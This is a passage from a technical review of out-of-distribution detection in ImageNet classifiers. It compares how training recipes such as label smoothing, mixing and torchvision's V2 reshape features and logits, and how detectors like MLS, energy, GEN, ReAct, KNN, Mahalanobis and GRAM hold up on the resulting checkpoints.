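| MoCo v3 | 100 → 300 → 1,000 | 69.0% → 72.8% → 74.6% | 84.1% → 85.3% → 85.6% |

Doubling the number of training epochs had no effect on separation with the simple recipe, but lowered AUROC by 0.8 points with the full V2 recipe. FPR95 for V2 rose more sharply, from 72.8% to 77.4% on near-OOD images and from 52.1% to 61.4% on far-OOD images. One plausible reason is that the extra epochs let the network fit the softened targets more closely, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this by lengthening training with label smoothing or mixing alone.

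PixMix and MoCo v3 report opposite effects of longer training, but they lengthen different kinds of training. MoCo v3 first learns features without labels, by matching different distorted views of the same image, and then trains a classifier on them. The epochs in the table are for the first stage. The MoCo v3 model with the shortest first stage is also a much weaker classifier than the others, so both its accuracy and its detection had more room to improve.

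The timm recipes don't show a steady decline either. Krumpl and colleagues report an average AUROC of 79.1% for A3 (100 epochs), 86.7% for A2 (300) and 84.7% for A1 (600). The shortest schedule gives the worst detection, and the drop from A2 to A1 coincides with the addition of label smoothing.

*Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) reports that nearly every detector got worse as text classifiers trained past convergence. The classifiers had converged after 3,000 training steps, and their validation loss did not rise through step 20,000. As with the full V2 recipe, FPR worsened more than AUROC.

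None of these experiments isolates the effect of V2's 600 epochs. Doubling a 100-epoch schedule gives little evidence about a sixfold increase, and the two longest timm schedules come with other changes. A developer can train with the simple recipe for 200 epochs with some confidence that detection won't get much worse, but there is no comparable evidence for 600 epochs.

### Vision transformers and the meaning of "strong" augmentation

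Müller and Hein provide the broadest evidence on transformers, with an evaluation of 296 public vision transformers (ViTs). Of these, 222 came from a systematic grid of settings. Each of the 222 was trained for 300 epochs on either ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K, with one of two weight decay strengths, one of seven augmentation levels, and with or without dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Each was then finetuned on ImageNet-1K for 20,000 steps at one of two learning rates. The other 74 models started from CLIP.

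They tested each model on NINCO and on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise patterns, which a good detector should reject easily.

For ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K, stronger augmentation improved both accuracy and MLS detection on NINCO, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two. It also improved MLS detection on the synthetic images. ViTs have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks and depend more on augmentation when training data are limited, so part of the improvement in detection probably came from a much better classifier.

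The stronger settings in this grid combine RandAugment with Mixup, which also softens the labels, so this result does not show that label-preserving augmentation caused the improvement. It does show that label-changing methods do not always hurt detection. If the finetuning stage used unmixed images, it may have reduced the harm by letting the last layer adjust to ordinary labels.

The table shows the share of NINCO images that each of seven ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K accepted, for the larger weight decay, no dropout and the lower finetuning learning rate. It includes the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average.

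| Augmentation | Accuracy | NINCO accepted, MLS | NINCO accepted, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 53.3% | 41.9% |
| Light 0 | 82.9% | 49.5% | 40.9% |
| Light 1 | 84.4% | 45.7% | 29.4% |
| Medium 1 | 84.5% | 46.5% | 31.9% |
| Medium 2 | 84.4% | 48.3% | 30.1% |
| Strong 1 | 84.0% | 48.5% | 30.3% |
| Strong 2 | 83.9% | 48.8% | 28.5% |

Some augmentation improved detection with both scores. Beyond the second light setting, detection got slightly worse with the MLS but held steady with the Mahalanobis score. In the other three series without dropout, detection with the MLS was also worse at the strongest setting than at the second light one, by 1.8 to 6.1 points. This fits the idea that Mixup harms the logits more than the features, but RandAugment also got stronger and accuracy fell slightly, so the table doesn't show whether Mixup was the cause.

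### When finetuning breaks a detector

The Mahalanobis score, unlike a plain distance, takes account of how much the training features vary in each direction. It uses the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\,(f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c)$$

A deviation of a given size counts for more in a direction where the training features hardly vary. With this score, Müller and Hein got the best NINCO results of their study, but many of the same models accepted large shares of the synthetic images. For the ViTs that started on ImageNet-21K, the outcome depended mainly on the weight decay before finetuning and the learning rate during it:

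| Weight decay | Finetuning rate | Models | Accuracy | NINCO accepted | Synthetic images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 14 | 80.3–84.5% | 28.5–41.9% | 0.0–1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 14 | 78.6–83.9% | 30.9–47.2% | 27.5–83.1% |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 13 | 79.4–84.3% | 29.6–51.1% | 0.0–57.0% |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 13 | 78.1–84.5% | 31.6–52.3% | 32.1–77.7% |

All 14 models with the larger weight decay and the lower finetuning rate rejected nearly every synthetic image. At the higher rate, every model failed badly, whatever its weight decay. A user could not have predicted these failures from accuracy or the NINCO result. With the MLS, by contrast, none of these models accepted more than 2.3% of the synthetic images. On NINCO, the MLS usually did better with the higher finetuning rate, so the best setting depends on the score.

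Müller and Hein suggest that larger weight decay gives the features a useful structure and that gentle finetuning preserves it. Their figures fit the claim about finetuning poorly. One model accepted 71.5% of the synthetic images before finetuning, 0.0% after finetuning at the lower learning rate and 48.1% after finetuning at the higher one, so gentle finetuning seems to have created the useful structure rather than preserved it.

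ViTs trained only on ImageNet-1K had the same weakness. With the Mahalanobis score, many accepted more than 65% of the synthetic images, even when trained with strong augmentation. The best again combined larger weight decay with a lower learning rate during finetuning. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) later normalised the features before computing the distance, which requires no retraining and greatly reduced the number of synthetic test sets on which detectors failed. Much of the problem may therefore come from differences in the length of the feature vectors, which normalisation removes.

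## How the recipes reshape the feature space

The last layer computes the logits from the features, so a training recipe can harm a logit score by changing the features, the last layer's weights, or both. The newer recipes do change the features. A ResNet-50 trained with V2 produces feature vectors about a third as long as the original network's, with far more values close to zero. Yet the KNN score, which uses only the features, separates ID from OOD images almost as well as it does with the original network.

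### Measuring a cloud of features

Running many images through a ResNet-50 gives a cloud of feature vectors in 2,048 dimensions. Four numbers describe the cloud's size and shape:

- The mean norm is the average length of the vectors.
- The total variance is the sum of the variances of all 2,048 features. It measures how widely the cloud spreads around its centre.
- The near-zero share is the fraction of individual feature values below 0.001.
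- The participation ratio estimates how many directions the cloud really spreads in.

The participation ratio needs a formula. Any cloud has a set of perpendicular principal directions along which its coordinates are uncorrelated. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th of them, then

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

In a two-dimensional feature space with three equally common classes, the images of tench, a fish, might sit at (−2, 0) and those of two poodle breeds at (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The variance is then 2 horizontally and 0.17 vertically. The participation ratio is 2.17² / (2² + 0.17²), or 1.17, because nearly all the variance lies along one line. Moving the breeds apart to (1, 1.73) and (1, −1.73) makes an equilateral triangle with a variance of 2 in both directions, which raises the participation ratio to 4² / (2² + 2²) = 2.

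Multiplying every feature vector by 10 would raise the mean norm tenfold and the total variance a hundredfold, but leave the participation ratio unchanged. The feature vectors can therefore shrink without their variance becoming concentrated in fewer directions.

### Four ResNet-50 checkpoints compared

Krumpl and colleagues measured these quantities on ImageNet test images for the original ResNet-50, the MixUp and CutMix checkpoints, and V2. They report each value relative to V2.

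| Statistic | Baseline | MixUp | CutMix | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 4.20 | 2.39 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Mean norm | 2.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the norm | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Near-zero share | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 1 |

They conclude that the three newer recipes progressively compress the feature space and make it sparser. Both the variance and the mean norm of the features fall at every step, but the number of dimensions they occupy does not. MixUp and CutMix lower the participation ratio a little, while V2's is twice the baseline's, so V2's features spread over more directions despite their smaller variance.

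V2's feature variance is also 4.2 times smaller than the baseline's. Dividing every baseline vector by 2.91 to match V2's shorter features would have made it about 8.5 times smaller (2.91²). Relative to squared length, V2's features therefore have about twice the baseline's variance from image to image. This matters for KNN, which scales every vector to unit length and so is unaffected by uniform shrinkage.

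The feature vectors did not shrink uniformly. Relative to the average length, the standard deviation of their lengths is about 2.2 times as large in V2 as in the baseline. Uniform shrinkage would also do little harm to the MLS, because it would scale all logits almost equally, but these differences in length directly affect the score. They could help or hurt OOD detection, depending on whether ID images have the longer vectors. *BootOOD* (2025) cites earlier work in which feature length carried information about unfamiliar inputs.

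Sparsity changes most abruptly. The share of near-zero features, those below 0.001, is about a hundred times larger in V2 than in the baseline. V2's share cannot exceed 100%, so the baseline's can be no more than one or two percent. ResNet-50 averages each feature over a 7 × 7 grid of image positions, so a value below 0.001 means that the corresponding pattern is almost absent from the whole image. Part of the increase is an artefact of the fixed threshold, because more values fall below 0.001 when the vectors are shorter, but a threefold shrinkage probably can't account for a hundredfold increase.

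The recipes also change the typical pattern of activations. In the baseline, the average activation on ID images is nearly constant across the 2,048 units, while iNaturalist images produce lower and more uneven activations. This difference changes progressively from MixUp to CutMix to V2, and detectors that depend on it fail accordingly.

These measurements cover one checkpoint per recipe, so they can't isolate the effect of each V2 ingredient. MixUp and CutMix evidently shorten the features even without label smoothing. The large rise in sparsity and the higher participation ratio appear only in V2, which adds label smoothing, weaker weight decay and several other changes. Label smoothing is a plausible cause of the higher participation ratio because of how it arranges the classes.

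### Evenly spaced clusters

Müller and colleagues explain this arrangement by treating each class's row of last-layer weights, $w_k$, as a template for the class. The squared distance between an image's features and a template is

$$\lVert f - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert f \rVert^2 - 2 f^\top w_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

For a given image, $\lVert f \rVert^2$ is the same for every class, and $\lVert w_k \rVert^2$ usually differs little between classes. The middle term contains the logit without the constant $b$, so a larger logit means a shorter distance to the template.

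Label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same target, which places an image equally far from all the wrong templates. At strength 0.1 with 1,000 classes, the optimal logit gap between the right class and each wrong class is 9.1. The squared distance to each wrong template should then exceed the squared distance to the right one by twice that, or 18.2.

Müller and colleagues visualized this by picking three classes, finding the plane through their three templates and projecting the features onto it. They used AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. Each class formed a broad cluster without label smoothing, but a much tighter one with it, and the tighter clusters sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Smoothing also made the projected values smaller on CIFAR-100, which is consistent with the shorter vectors of V2.

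The effect was different for similar classes. On ImageNet, toy poodles and miniature poodles lay close together without smoothing, and individual poodle images varied continuously in how much they resembled the tench. With smoothing, the poodles lay along an arc at a constant distance from the tench, and this variation almost vanished. The two breeds were hard to separate in both networks, even on training images.

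The tightness of the clusters is partly specific to the training images. In the CIFAR-100 network trained with label smoothing, one class that formed a very compact cluster on training images spread out towards the centre of the triangle on validation images. KNN's distances for new ID images include this extra spread. The plots also cover only three classes at a time, so they don't show how regular the arrangement is across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

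In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet with each of nine losses. Every loss that gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy also separated the classes more in feature space, apparently by reducing the variation within each class. Accuracy was 77.0% with ordinary cross-entropy, 77.6% with label smoothing, and 77.9% with binary cross-entropy, the loss in timm's A recipes.

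They also compared how networks trained with different losses arranged the same images at each depth, using a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale. Most layers were nearly alike across losses, and consistent differences appeared only from about the thirteenth of the network's sixteen blocks onward. The loss therefore changes more than the final linear layer, but has little effect on earlier features.

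The more separated features were less useful for new classes. When Kornblith and colleagues froze the features and trained a linear classifier to recognise car models, accuracy was 60.3% for features trained with ordinary cross-entropy, 54.8% with label smoothing and 56.1% with binary cross-entropy. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, label smoothing lowered accuracy on cars from 28.9% to 27.3% but raised it on pets from 88.8% to 91.5%. A network can discard fine differences between car models and lose little accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. These results do not settle what happens to OOD detection, because it only requires the features of unfamiliar cars to be far from those of familiar images, not from each other.

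### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme form of this clustering. Papyan and colleagues first described it in networks trained well past the point where they classify every training image correctly. It has four parts, which researchers number NC1 to NC4:

- NC1: the features of each class shrink to a single point, the class average. Formally, the covariance of the features around their own class averages goes to zero.
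- NC2: the class averages, measured from the centre of the cloud, have equal lengths and are as far apart in angle as possible.
- NC3: the last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as its class average.
- NC4: the classifier simply chooses the class with the nearest average.

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages is $-1/(K-1)$. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, and the angles at its centre are 120°. With 1,000 classes, the angles are just over 90°.

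Real networks rarely collapse fully, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that the same geometric trends appear across many architectures before full convergence. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) point out in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that collapse on the training images often does not carry over to the test set.

Complete collapse would also give a participation ratio of 999, because 1,000 equally common classes at the corners of a simplex have equal variance in 999 directions and none in the rest. Ordinary training leaves related classes close together, as in the first poodle example, which concentrates the variance in fewer directions. A partial move towards the simplex could therefore explain why V2's participation ratio is higher than the baseline's. The available statistics can't confirm this, because total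 variance includes both the spread within classes and the spread between them, and neural collapse reduces only the spread within classes.

Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps OOD detection. Those who think it does argue that compact classes leave more empty space for unfamiliar images to fall into. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG-17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using the energy score and four OOD datasets. More collapsed layers detected OOD images better (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were less useful for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60), in line with the car results. They then built a network with a fixed simplex near the output to force collapse there, and report that this improved detection.

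However, layers of one network differ in many ways besides collapse, so the correlation is weak evidence of what changing the recipe will do. Label smoothing is a counterexample. Harun and colleagues note that it intensifies collapse, yet it lowered the AUROC of the same energy score by 4.5 points on ImageNet-200.

Two papers describe harm from collapse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a training penalty that makes each class more compact, worsens OOD detection. The alternative it prefers, scaling features to unit length, also causes early collapse, so its objection is to forcing compactness rather than to every form of collapse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse squeezes the variance into the few directions that separate the known classes, so the network misses simple geometric structures outside them. This concern should be greatest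 with few classes, because full collapse leaves 9 directions for a ten-class dataset but 999 of ResNet-50's 2,048 for ImageNet.

All of these arguments depend on where the network places OOD images in feature space, but collapse describes only the training images. A compact cluster of terrier images makes an unfamiliar animal easier to detect if its features fall outside the cluster, but harder if they fall inside.

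Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that collapse may mainly change which detector works best, which would reconcile the results. They trained networks on four datasets of small images and measured eight aspects of collapse in each network. Networks with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of detectors, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Scores that compare an image with class prototypes or decision boundaries did better when the features had collapsed more, while scores that use gradients or the overall shape of the feature cloud did better when they had collapsed less. The training methods differ from torchvision's recipes, so the comparison doesn't show how any given score will behave on V2.

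### Tighter clusters and the KNN score

KNN should benefit most directly from compact classes. *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* claims that label smoothing pulls images of the same class together faster than images of different classes, and that this makes nearest-neighbour detection more accurate.

The theoretical argument assumes, without proving it, that smoothing shrinks distances by a larger factor for ID images than for OOD images. Suppose an ID image lies 2 units from its nearest training neighbour and an OOD image lies 5 units away. If smoothing halves the ID distance and shortens the OOD distance by a fifth, they become 1 and 4, and the ratio of OOD to ID distance grows from 2.5 to 4. The proof shows that such a contraction raises this ratio under certain conditions on the data.

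Shrinking ID values more than OOD values narrows the gap between them when the values are logits, which are larger for ID images, and widens it when they are KNN distances, which are smaller for ID images. Smoothing could therefore damage the MLS while improving KNN.

Experiments on small networks mostly supported the claim. For a LeNet-5 trained on house numbers, smoothing at strength 0.1 raised the AUROC from 72.2% to 85.5% with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and from 85.7% to 90.6% with photographs of faces. For a three-layer network trained on pictures of clothing, it raised the AUROC on handwritten digits from 96.9% to 99.7%. In one of the exceptions, a network trained on digits got slightly worse at detecting another set of handwritten characters, with the AUROC falling from 96.6% to 95.0%.

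Xiong and colleagues tested KNN with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200. The table compares KNN with MLS on the same networks. The V2 row uses the full recipe with 200 epochs, and the other rows use 100.

| Training | KNN, near-OOD | KNN, far-OOD | MLS, near-OOD | MLS, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 81.59% | 91.49% | 82.90% | 91.11% |
| Label smoothing | 81.37% | 91.14% | 80.74% | 87.25% |
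| Mixup or CutMix at random | 80.98% | 90.17% | 81.48% | 88.70% |
| Smoothing and mixing | 81.03% | 90.29% | 79.85% | 86.75% |
| The same, with TrivialAugment and Random Erasing | 81.24% | 89.70% | 79.18% | 86.50% |
| Full V2 recipe | 82.32% | 90.92% | 78.11% | 85.80% |

The small drops in KNN's performance from smoothing are evidence against the hypothesis, and the results on small images do not support it either. On CIFAR-100, smoothing lowered KNN's AUROC from 80.18% to 78.84% for near-OOD images and from 82.40% to 81.24% for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, AUROC fell by 0.6 points for near-OOD images and rose by 0.2 points for far-OOD images. Across all six comparisons, AUROC improved slightly in one, and FPR95 also improved in only one.

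Differences in how KNN was computed may explain part of the disagreement. The hypothesis paper measured distances without scaling vectors to unit length, and averaged them over several layers, including the logits. Smoothing shrinks the logits and probably the features, and unit-length scaling discards any information in that shrinkage. The earlier networks were also much weaker, so they had more room for improvement. The ResNet-18 results are the better guide for modern ImageNet classifiers, and they give no reason to expect smoothing to improve KNN detection.

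The full V2 recipe scores 0.73 points higher than the simple one on near-OOD images and 0.57 points lower on far-OOD images. Smoothing is unlikely to explain the near-OOD gain, since the combination of all label and image changes still scores below the simple recipe. The gain appears when the remaining step adds weight averaging, the weight-decay change and another 100 epochs. The full recipe's gain is much larger on CIFAR-10, where KNN's AUROC rises from 90.64% to 93.30% on near-OOD images and from 92.96% to 96.66% on far-OOD images, while the MLS barely changes.

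### How much of the damage lies in the features

Averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, the full V2 recipe cost the MLS 5.1 points on ImageNet-200 and left KNN where it was. The torchvision checkpoints for the full ImageNet show almost the same contrast:

| Score and OOD group | V1 AUROC | V2 AUROC | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN, near-OOD | 71.10% | 70.76% | −0.34 |
| KNN, far-OOD | 90.18% | 89.07% | −1.11 |
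| MLS, near-OOD | 76.46% | 69.20% | −7.26 |
| MLS, far-OOD | 89.58% | 76.47% | −13.11 |

The far-OOD rows are more informative, because KNN was already weak on near-OOD images with V1 and had less room to fall. On far-OOD images, the two scores were within a point of each other with V1 and almost 13 points apart with V2. Torchvision's transformers show a smaller gap in the same direction, with KNN beating the MLS on far-OOD images by 4.6 points for Swin-T and 7.3 for ViT-B/16, although neither model has a V1 baseline.

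The recipes therefore damage the MLS mostly by changing how the last layer turns features into logits. The directions of the feature vectors still distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones nearly as well as before, but the largest logit no longer reflects that difference. Xiong and colleagues also conclude that the harm is greatest in the logits and much smaller in the features.

KNN tests the features only partially, because it ignores their length and uses only an image's neighbourhood. NNGuide, which uses both features and logits, still scores about nine points lower on V2 than on V1 after the last layer is refitted, and Xiong and colleagues attribute this to impaired features. KNN does worse under CutMix, which also suggests that the features are impaired. The features probably have some damage that KNN barely detects and that replacing the last layer cannot repair.

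## Choosing a detection score for a given checkpoint

A developer who has to use a checkpoint as it is can still choose the detection score. On V2, GEN's AUROC is almost 30 points higher than energy's. A detector's performance depends heavily on which part of the network it uses, because the newer recipes disturb the logits and the pattern of activations far more than the directions of the feature vectors.

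| Group | Detectors | What the score uses |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | MSP, MLS, energy, GEN | The last layer's output, before or after softmax |
| Reshaped activations | ReAct, ASH, SCALE | Logits from clipped or rescaled features |
| Distances | KNN, Mahalanobis, fDBD | The position of the features relative to training images, class averages or class boundaries |
| Earlier layers | GRAM | Patterns of activity inside the network |

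The groups overlap somewhat. fDBD uses logits as well as features, and ReAct, ASH and SCALE usually finish by computing an energy score.

### Logits: GEN and energy

GEN is a form of entropy that uses the $M$ largest softmax probabilities instead of only the top one:

$$S_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_{j \in \text{top } M} p_j^{\gamma}\,(1-p_j)^{\gamma}$$

Common settings for ImageNet are $M = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. This small exponent gives tiny probabilities a lot of weight. Suppose two images both have an MSP of 0.9, but the remaining 10% falls on a single other class for the first image and is spread evenly over 99 classes for the second. Their GEN scores are −1.6 and −50.4. An image that could be either of two terriers therefore scores much higher than one that faintly resembles a hundred classes.

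GEN uses only probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the score. This probably helps on V2, but MSP has the same property and still lost 3.6 points there. The information GEN takes from the smaller probabilities must therefore matter too.

Energy does depend on the overall level of the logits, and it is more fragile than MLS when the logits are small. Rearranging the identity that links the three basic scores shows why:

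$$S_{\text{energy}} = S_{\text{MLS}} - \log S_{\text{MSP}}$$

The last term adds to the largest logit, and it adds more as confidence falls. In a confident network it is close to zero for most images, so energy and MLS are nearly equal. V2 is not confident, and Krumpl and colleagues measured its ECE at 41.3%, which would mean an average confidence of about 40% if the whole error is underconfidence.

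For example, an ID image might have a confidence of 0.4 and an OOD image a confidence of 0.1, with the other 999 logits equal to zero for both images.

| Image | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| ID, confidence 0.4 | 6.50 | 7.42 |
| OOD, confidence 0.1 | 4.71 | 7.01 |
| The same OOD image, 0.5 added to every logit | 5.21 | 7.51 |

The ID image leads by 1.79 on MLS but by only 0.41 on energy, because energy adds more to the largest logit of the less confident image. Raising the OOD image's logits by 0.5 would therefore reverse the energy ranking but not the MLS ranking. If the largest logits were 15 and 12, the energies would be 15.00 and 12.01, and the same shift wouldn't change the order. The example explains how energy can fail before MLS does, but it doesn't predict the size of the loss on V2, because real images have more than one nonzero logit.

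### Activations clipped or rescaled before the logits

ReAct changes the features before they reach the last layer:

1. Collect the feature values of many training images and choose a cap, such as their 90th percentile.
2. For a new image, replace every feature above the cap with the cap itself.
3. Pass the clipped features through the last layer and compute the energy score.

The method assumes that ID images activate all units about equally, while OOD images have lower activations overall but a few large spikes. Suppose an image has four features and the predicted class has a weight of 1 for each. An ID image with features 1, 1, 1 and 1 gets a logit of 4, and an OOD image with features 0, 0, 0 and 3.5 gets 3.5. Capping each feature at 1.2 leaves the ID logit at 4 and lowers the OOD logit to 1.2.

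The V1 network fits this assumption, but V2's features are sparse. If the ID image had features 0, 0, 1 and 3 and the OOD image had four features of 0.8, their logits would be 4 and 3.2 before clipping, and 2.2 and 3.2 after clipping at 1.2. The OOD image would then have the higher logit, because clipping would shrink the large feature that distinguished the ID image.

Krumpl and colleagues measured the effect with iNaturalist as the OOD set. The table gives the FPR95 of ReAct and of plain MLS on the same four ResNet-50 checkpoints.

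| Checkpoint | ReAct | MLS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.75% | 30.62% |
| MixUp | 40.46% | 57.70% |
| CutMix | 58.51% | 70.93% |
| V2 | 88.55% | 77.52% |

ReAct almost halves the FPR95 of MLS on the baseline and is clearly better on the MixUp and CutMix checkpoints, but on V2 it is worse than leaving the features unchanged. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the cause, because Krumpl and colleagues chose the clipping threshold separately for each model, from the 70th to the 99th percentile, using a validation set with both ID and OOD images. Clipping at the 99th percentile changes very little, so the energy score in the final step probably causes much of the failure on V2.

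SCALE multiplies all of an image's features by the same factor, $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those above a chosen percentile. For example, suppose two images each have four features that add up to 10, and the top half counts as large. Features of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give an $r$ of 10/6 and a factor of 5.3, while features of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give an $r$ of 10/8 and a factor of 3.5. SCALE therefore enlarges the logits more when the features are more even, which helps detection as long as ID images have more even features than OOD images.

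ASH, which sets an image's smallest features to zero and rescales the rest, depends on much the same pattern and fails in the same way. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, its AUROC fell by 30 points between V1 and V2, while KNN's fell by less than one.

### Distances in feature space

KNN compares an image with stored training images, whereas fDBD measures how far its features lie from the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class. On the boundary with class $k$, the two logits are equal. The distance to it is the lead of the predicted class's logit divided by the distance between the two classes' weight rows. With a lead of 6 and weight rows 2 apart, the boundary is 3 units away. fDBD averages these distances over all other classes and divides by the distance between the image's features and the average training features $\mu$:

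$$S_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{\lVert f-\mu\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i^*}\frac{v_{i^*}-v_k}{\lVert w_{i^*}-w_k\rVert}$$

ID images tend to lie further from the boundaries than OOD images at the same distance from the centre. Dividing by the distance from the centre also makes fDBD less sensitive than MLS or energy to the overall size of the activations.

The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the features. It rests on a stronger assumption, that the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix. If this were true, feature vectors with 1,000 or more dimensions would have nearly the same length within each class. *Mahalanobis++* reports that in a SwinV2 transformer the lengths vary far more than this, both within and between classes.

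As a result, images with short feature vectors get small Mahalanobis distances and pass as ID, whatever they show. In one test on the same transformer, the researchers multiplied only the OOD features by a constant. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the features and accepted every one when they halved them. It also accepted a vector of zeros.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a class average lies at (10, 0), and the features vary a lot in length (variance 25) but little sideways (variance 0.25). An OOD image at (8, 6) has the normal length of 10 but points in an unfamiliar direction. Its squared distance from the average is 4/25 + 36/0.25, or about 144. At half the length, (4, 3), the squared distance is about 37, and at the origin it is 4.

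The Mahalanobis++ score removes differences in length by dividing each training vector by its own length before computing the class averages and the covariance. It also divides each new image's vector by its length, then applies the original formula. This lowered the average FPR95 across 44 ImageNet models and the five OpenOOD test sets from 42.5% to 34.9%, with reductions for 41 of the models.

Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with the "augreg" recipe, which was also used for the grid of models that Müller and Hein studied. Their feature lengths already vary little, so normalising them brings no benefit. Different finetuning settings can remove this advantage. With the original Mahalanobis score, one ViT-B/16 trained with this recipe accepted 25.7% of OOD images, while another, finetuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings, accepted 54.2%.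 With normalised features, they accepted 28.3% and 38.2%, respectively.

The third exception is a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy. It is probably V2, since its accuracy matches V2's and the energy score fails on both. The table shows its FPR95 beside those of four newer architectures, all trained without ImageNet-21K, which contains the SSB-hard categories.

| Score | ResNet-50 (80.9%) | ConvNeXt-B | SwinV2-B | DeiT3-B/16 | ViT-B/16 augreg |
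|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 61.4% | 62.4% | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| MLS | 75.8% | 70.2% | 60.5% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 90.9% | 66.2% | 82.3% | 59.6% |
| GEN | 65.4% | 60.1% | 49.9% | 46.0% | 61.5% |
| ASH | 80.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.2% | 90.2% |
| KNN | 67.8% | 58.7% | 55.0% | 66.1% | 65.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 54.2% | 47.9% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0% | 44.6% | 40.1% | 46.7% | 48.0% |

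These figures may not be comparable with the FPR95 values of Krumpl and colleagues, who used OpenOOD's code and so perhaps its reversed convention.

On the ResNet-50, the original Mahalanobis score has the lowest average FPR95, but the best choice depends on whether the OOD images are near or far. Normalising the features lowered FPR95 on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. The original score is also riskier when the training recipe is unclear. On another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same class together, it accepted 95.5% of OOD images, compared with 44.5% with normalised features.

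GEN accepted fewer OOD images than MSP on all 44 models, although both need only the softmax probabilities. ASH did badly on almost all networks other than those it was developed for.

ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of how far the features lie outside their usual subspace, is harder to judge. On the ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy, it accepted 53.1% of OOD images, about as few as the Mahalanobis scores did. But in tests by Xiong and colleagues, it did little better than chance on V2. If the checkpoint is the same, the discrepancy probably comes from a difference in implementation or settings, and a developer should check ViM's result before relying on it.

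The distance scores also differ in storage. With ResNet-50 at four bytes per number, KNN takes about 10 GB to store the features of all ImageNet training images. The Mahalanobis scores need only 1,000 class averages and one covariance matrix, about 25 MB in total.

### Statistics of earlier layers

GRAM checks whether the network's channels are active together in the usual way. A channel is a map of where a certain pattern occurs in the image.

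1. For each layer, multiply every pair of channels position by position and add up the products. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, has a large entry where two channels are active in the same places. GRAM repeats this with the activations raised to several powers.
2. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images.
3. For a new image, compare its entries with the ranges of the predicted class. An entry inside its range counts as 0. An entry outside counts as the distance to the range, relative to the limit it crosses. With a range of 2 to 10, a value of 15 counts as 0.5.
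4. Add up these deviations within each layer, rescale the totals so that no layer dominates, and add them together. A high total marks the image as OOD.

GRAM uses the network's output only to look up the predicted class, which helps explain why it detects OOD images but not classification errors. It also relies on earlier layers, which change little with the choice of loss, and this probably protects it from label smoothing and mixing.

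GRAM's drawbacks are that it has to store ranges for every class and layer, and that implementations differ. Krumpl and colleagues used a modified copy of OpenOOD because that copy's version of GRAM follows the original method and includes the intermediate layers. A developer who uses a different implementation may get quite different results.

### Why no detector is best everywhere

Krumpl and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in AUROC comes from each source, across 56 ResNet-50 models, 21 detectors and four kinds of OOD images. The four kinds were near-OOD images, far-OOD images, synthetic patterns, and a group combining handwritten digits with clothing pictures.

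| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Kind of OOD image | 34.2% |
| Combination of model and detector | 21.1% |
| Model alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Other combinations and unexplained variation | 28.0% |

The combination of model and detector accounts for three times as much variation as the detector alone. If ASH scored 20 points higher than KNN on one model and 20 points lower on another, for example, the two detectors would be equal on average, and the entire difference would be attributed to the combination. The combination's share of the variation rises to about a third when near-OOD images are left out, because nearly all detectors struggle on those and so differ less. The exact shares depend on the models in the study, some of which have accuracies below 60%.

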